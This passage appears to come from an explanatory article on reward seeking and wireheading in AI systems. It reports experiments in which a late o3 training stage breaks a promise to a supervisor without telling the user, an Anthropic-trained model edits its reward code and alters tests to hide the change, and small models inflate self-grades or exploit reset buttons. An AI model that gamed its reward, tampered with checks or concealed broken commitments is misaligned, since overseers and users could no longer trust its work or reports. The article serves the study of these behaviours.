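They then applied it to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, which makes it less likely that later stages had simply become better at absorbing documents.

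A more serious test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

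The change of belief roughly doubled the early model's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late model's odds by about 68. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late model recalls that leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure, works out that the grader will only run the tests, and breaks its promise without telling the user.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward shapes behaviour but never becomes something a model thinks about. They fit better with Turner's actual position, which allows for some desire for reward, although the late model's concern for the grader doesn't look weak. The test can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. Breaking the promise also didn't interfere with the reward channel, so the o3 experiment found a possible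 motive for active wireheading but no wireheading.

The effect may not be general. Højmark and colleagues found it in models that other researchers had trained to hack their rewards, but its size varied widely. On one coding feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The amount or kind of training could explain the difference, since reinforcement learning covers many different procedures.

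### Language models with access to their own reward

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put it in a setting where it could edit the code that calculated its reward, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A version without the earlier training never edited the reward code in 100,000 trials.

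The model had learned to game easier tasks, and it occasionally went on to edit its reward when it had the opportunity. It hadn't stumbled on editing its reward during training, so this wasn't an accident that became a habit. Training it to stop gaming the easier tasks made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it.

David Africa and Hans Ting made the opportunity far more obvious. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. They compared three arrangements:

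- An external measure of quality set the reward.
- The model also graded its own answer, but the external measure still set the reward.
- The model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. With external rewards, both were around 0.20. The gap between self-grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so more than half of the gap appeared without any incentive to inflate the grade. Part of the gap may come from the external measure of accuracy, which compares a summary's wording with a reference version and can give a good summary a low score.

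Inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got 75 percent of the sums right, so a model can tamper without giving up the task.

The models could have behaved like this without seeking reward. If the grades a model writes vary by chance, REINFORCE, the training method Africa and Ting used, will make the high ones more likely. The model causes the false score and training teaches it to keep doing so, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model aims at reward or has only learned to write large numbers.

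In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered questions about itself and then rated each answer from 0 to 9. Training used that rating as the reward for the answer, but rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number. The model could therefore gain by writing answers it would rate highly, but had no direct incentive to rate more generously. One of the 60 runs ended with the model describing its own answer as "a complete and well-structured draft", worth 10 out of 10. Others ended with talk of bliss, loyalty to a political party or strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, but the variety suggests that control over a reward doesn't lead to any one kind of behaviour.

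Some models also end up tampering without training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned classic gridworlds into text. In one, an agent should water tomatoes but can instead step onto a tile that makes every tomato look watered, much like a delusion box. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.3 and its true reward 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. The prompts didn't mention the goal or how to earn reward, so GPT-5-mini's high observed reward isn't good evidence that it was seeking reward.

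### A reward with a ceiling

A model that sets its own grade can give itself a perfect score at every step. Some researchers have proposed limiting the total reward an agent can receive, so that it should have little to gain from gaming the signal. Metoyer (2026) tested this idea in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with agents that have something like hunger.

The agents learned to solve small mazes. In the main one, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal on step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640, so a solution in 20 steps earns about 0.97. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5, grows by a fixed amount at every step, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. Together they form a drive,

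D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three needs. At each step the agent earns the amount by which D has fallen, or loses the amount by which it has risen. Over an episode, these rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D_T the drive at the end. Everything in between cancels. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below 0, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs. Metoyer proves that discounting doesn't raise this limit.

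Some agents could also tamper, using an action that reset all three needs to 0 and did nothing else. An agent that takes this action on its first step receives the whole 0.75 at once. After that, the action can only restore the reward the agent has lost since last using it. For example, if the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps. By then the agent has lost 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, and taking the action again restores it.

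An agent that maximised its total reward would still solve the maze. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each maze and found that, at the growth rates in the tampering experiments, an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by pressing once or twice and also reaching the goal. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. On a smaller grid, where the best policy could be calculated exactly, that policy pressed once when needs grew slowly and twice when they grew faster, and reached the goal in both cases.

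The trained agents behaved differently. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a widely used algorithm related to REINFORCE, and ran each version 20 times from different random starting points. The second column below refers to a common technique that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Runs that solved DoorKey without the reset | Runs that solved it with the reset | Steps spent pressing |
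|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

In total, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. In a second maze, KeyCorridor, the reset lowered the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to none.

The failed agents' choices were still almost random at the end of training, and they had not settled into pressing the button constantly. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six, and wandered until time nearly ran out. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the button 14.3 percent of the time. Agents with slowly growing needs pressed it less often than that, and agents with faster-growing needs pressed it more. Metoyer therefore cautions against saying that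 PPO "learns to tamper". It would be safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task and that its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

When Metoyer replayed the final DoorKey agents, they collected 93 to 96 percent of the maximum discounted reward available from their needs. Their total reward was still less than half of what the best solutions found for the same mazes would have earned. In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, inflating the grade was the best way to earn reward, whereas the DoorKey agents did badly by both the designer's standard and their own reward.

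Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a full episode, which probably keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75 without any learning. The agent gets frequent small rewards for pressing and only rarely a reward for the goal, so training may adjust when it presses and nothing else. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, typically early in training. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had ever partly learned to reach it.

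The same signal helped when agents couldn't tamper with it. With rescaling on, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey without a reward for needs. All 20 solved it when that reward was added with slow growth, but only 1 did when the reset was then added.

Agents could also exploit their needs without the reset, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. At a growth rate of 1/30, they did so in 18 of 20 DoorKey runs. This is reward hacking rather than tampering, because each pick-up actually happened and the needs registered it correctly. It didn't benefit the agents either, since the other two needs kept growing. None of the agents in the KeyCorridor runs ended up with this habit, although Metoyer had predicted they would.

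### Charging for each press

If pressing is so easy that it crowds out learning, a small penalty might help. Metoyer subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent pressed, using DoorKey with slow growth and rescaling on.

| Price per press | Runs that solved the maze | Steps spent pressing | Runs averaging at least one press per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 20 |
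| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0 |

On the small grid, the best policy stopped pressing once the penalty for pressing rose above about 0.011, so its behaviour would also change between 0.01 and 0.1. But at 0.01 the best policy still reached the goal and pressed only once, whereas most of the trained agents failed to reach it and pressed about 27 times per episode. Metoyer had expected only three runs to succeed at a penalty of 0.1.

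The penalty for each press may work by discouraging aimless behaviour. An agent that pressed at random for a whole episode would lose about 0.9 in reward at a penalty of 0.01, only a little more than it could earn by meeting its needs. At a penalty of 0.1 it would lose about 9, so training would strongly favour pressing less often. The maze then becomes worth learning, although agents learned it more slowly than they did without the reset.

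A designer can penalize a button press only if the designer knows that pressing the button is tampering and can detect it, and a designer who knew this could usually remove the button instead. The experiment also covers just two small mazes and one learning algorithm. Metoyer never varied the PPO setting that encourages random actions, and that setting could matter a great deal for agents that stayed almost random.

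Çağatan and Zhao did vary it when they trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on their text gridworlds, but it didn't help. The models settled on whatever earned reward early and never discovered the safer strategies. That is a similar failure to explore, though in at least one of those gridworlds the unsafe strategy also earns the most reward.

### Whether the pressing counts as active

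Active wireheading doesn't have to be deliberate, so a random press counts if it is effective. The same applies to the robot that drove over a sock, except that it did so only once. Metoyer calls the behaviour wireheading and, using Everitt and colleagues' terms, classes it as tampering with the input of the reward function. Armstrong's definition probably includes it too, since the agent manipulates a narrow channel.

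Gao's narrower definition excludes it because the button changes the needs from which the program calculates reward, not the reward signal itself. Herd and colleagues would also exclude it unless the agent was deliberately making its goals easier to reach, which the experiment does not show. In one of the four versions, agents pressed the button on 9.6 percent of steps when it worked and on 8.1 percent when it did nothing.

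Heinisch's two terms fit this case better than most. Agents whose needs grew quickly pressed the button more than chance would predict, which suggests that they were exploiting it and so were "wireheaded". Showing that they wireheaded themselves would require evidence that they pressed it on purpose. The agents can observe their own needs, so an experimenter could raise those needs artificially and count the presses. If the number didn't change, the agents would be pressing regardless of their needs.
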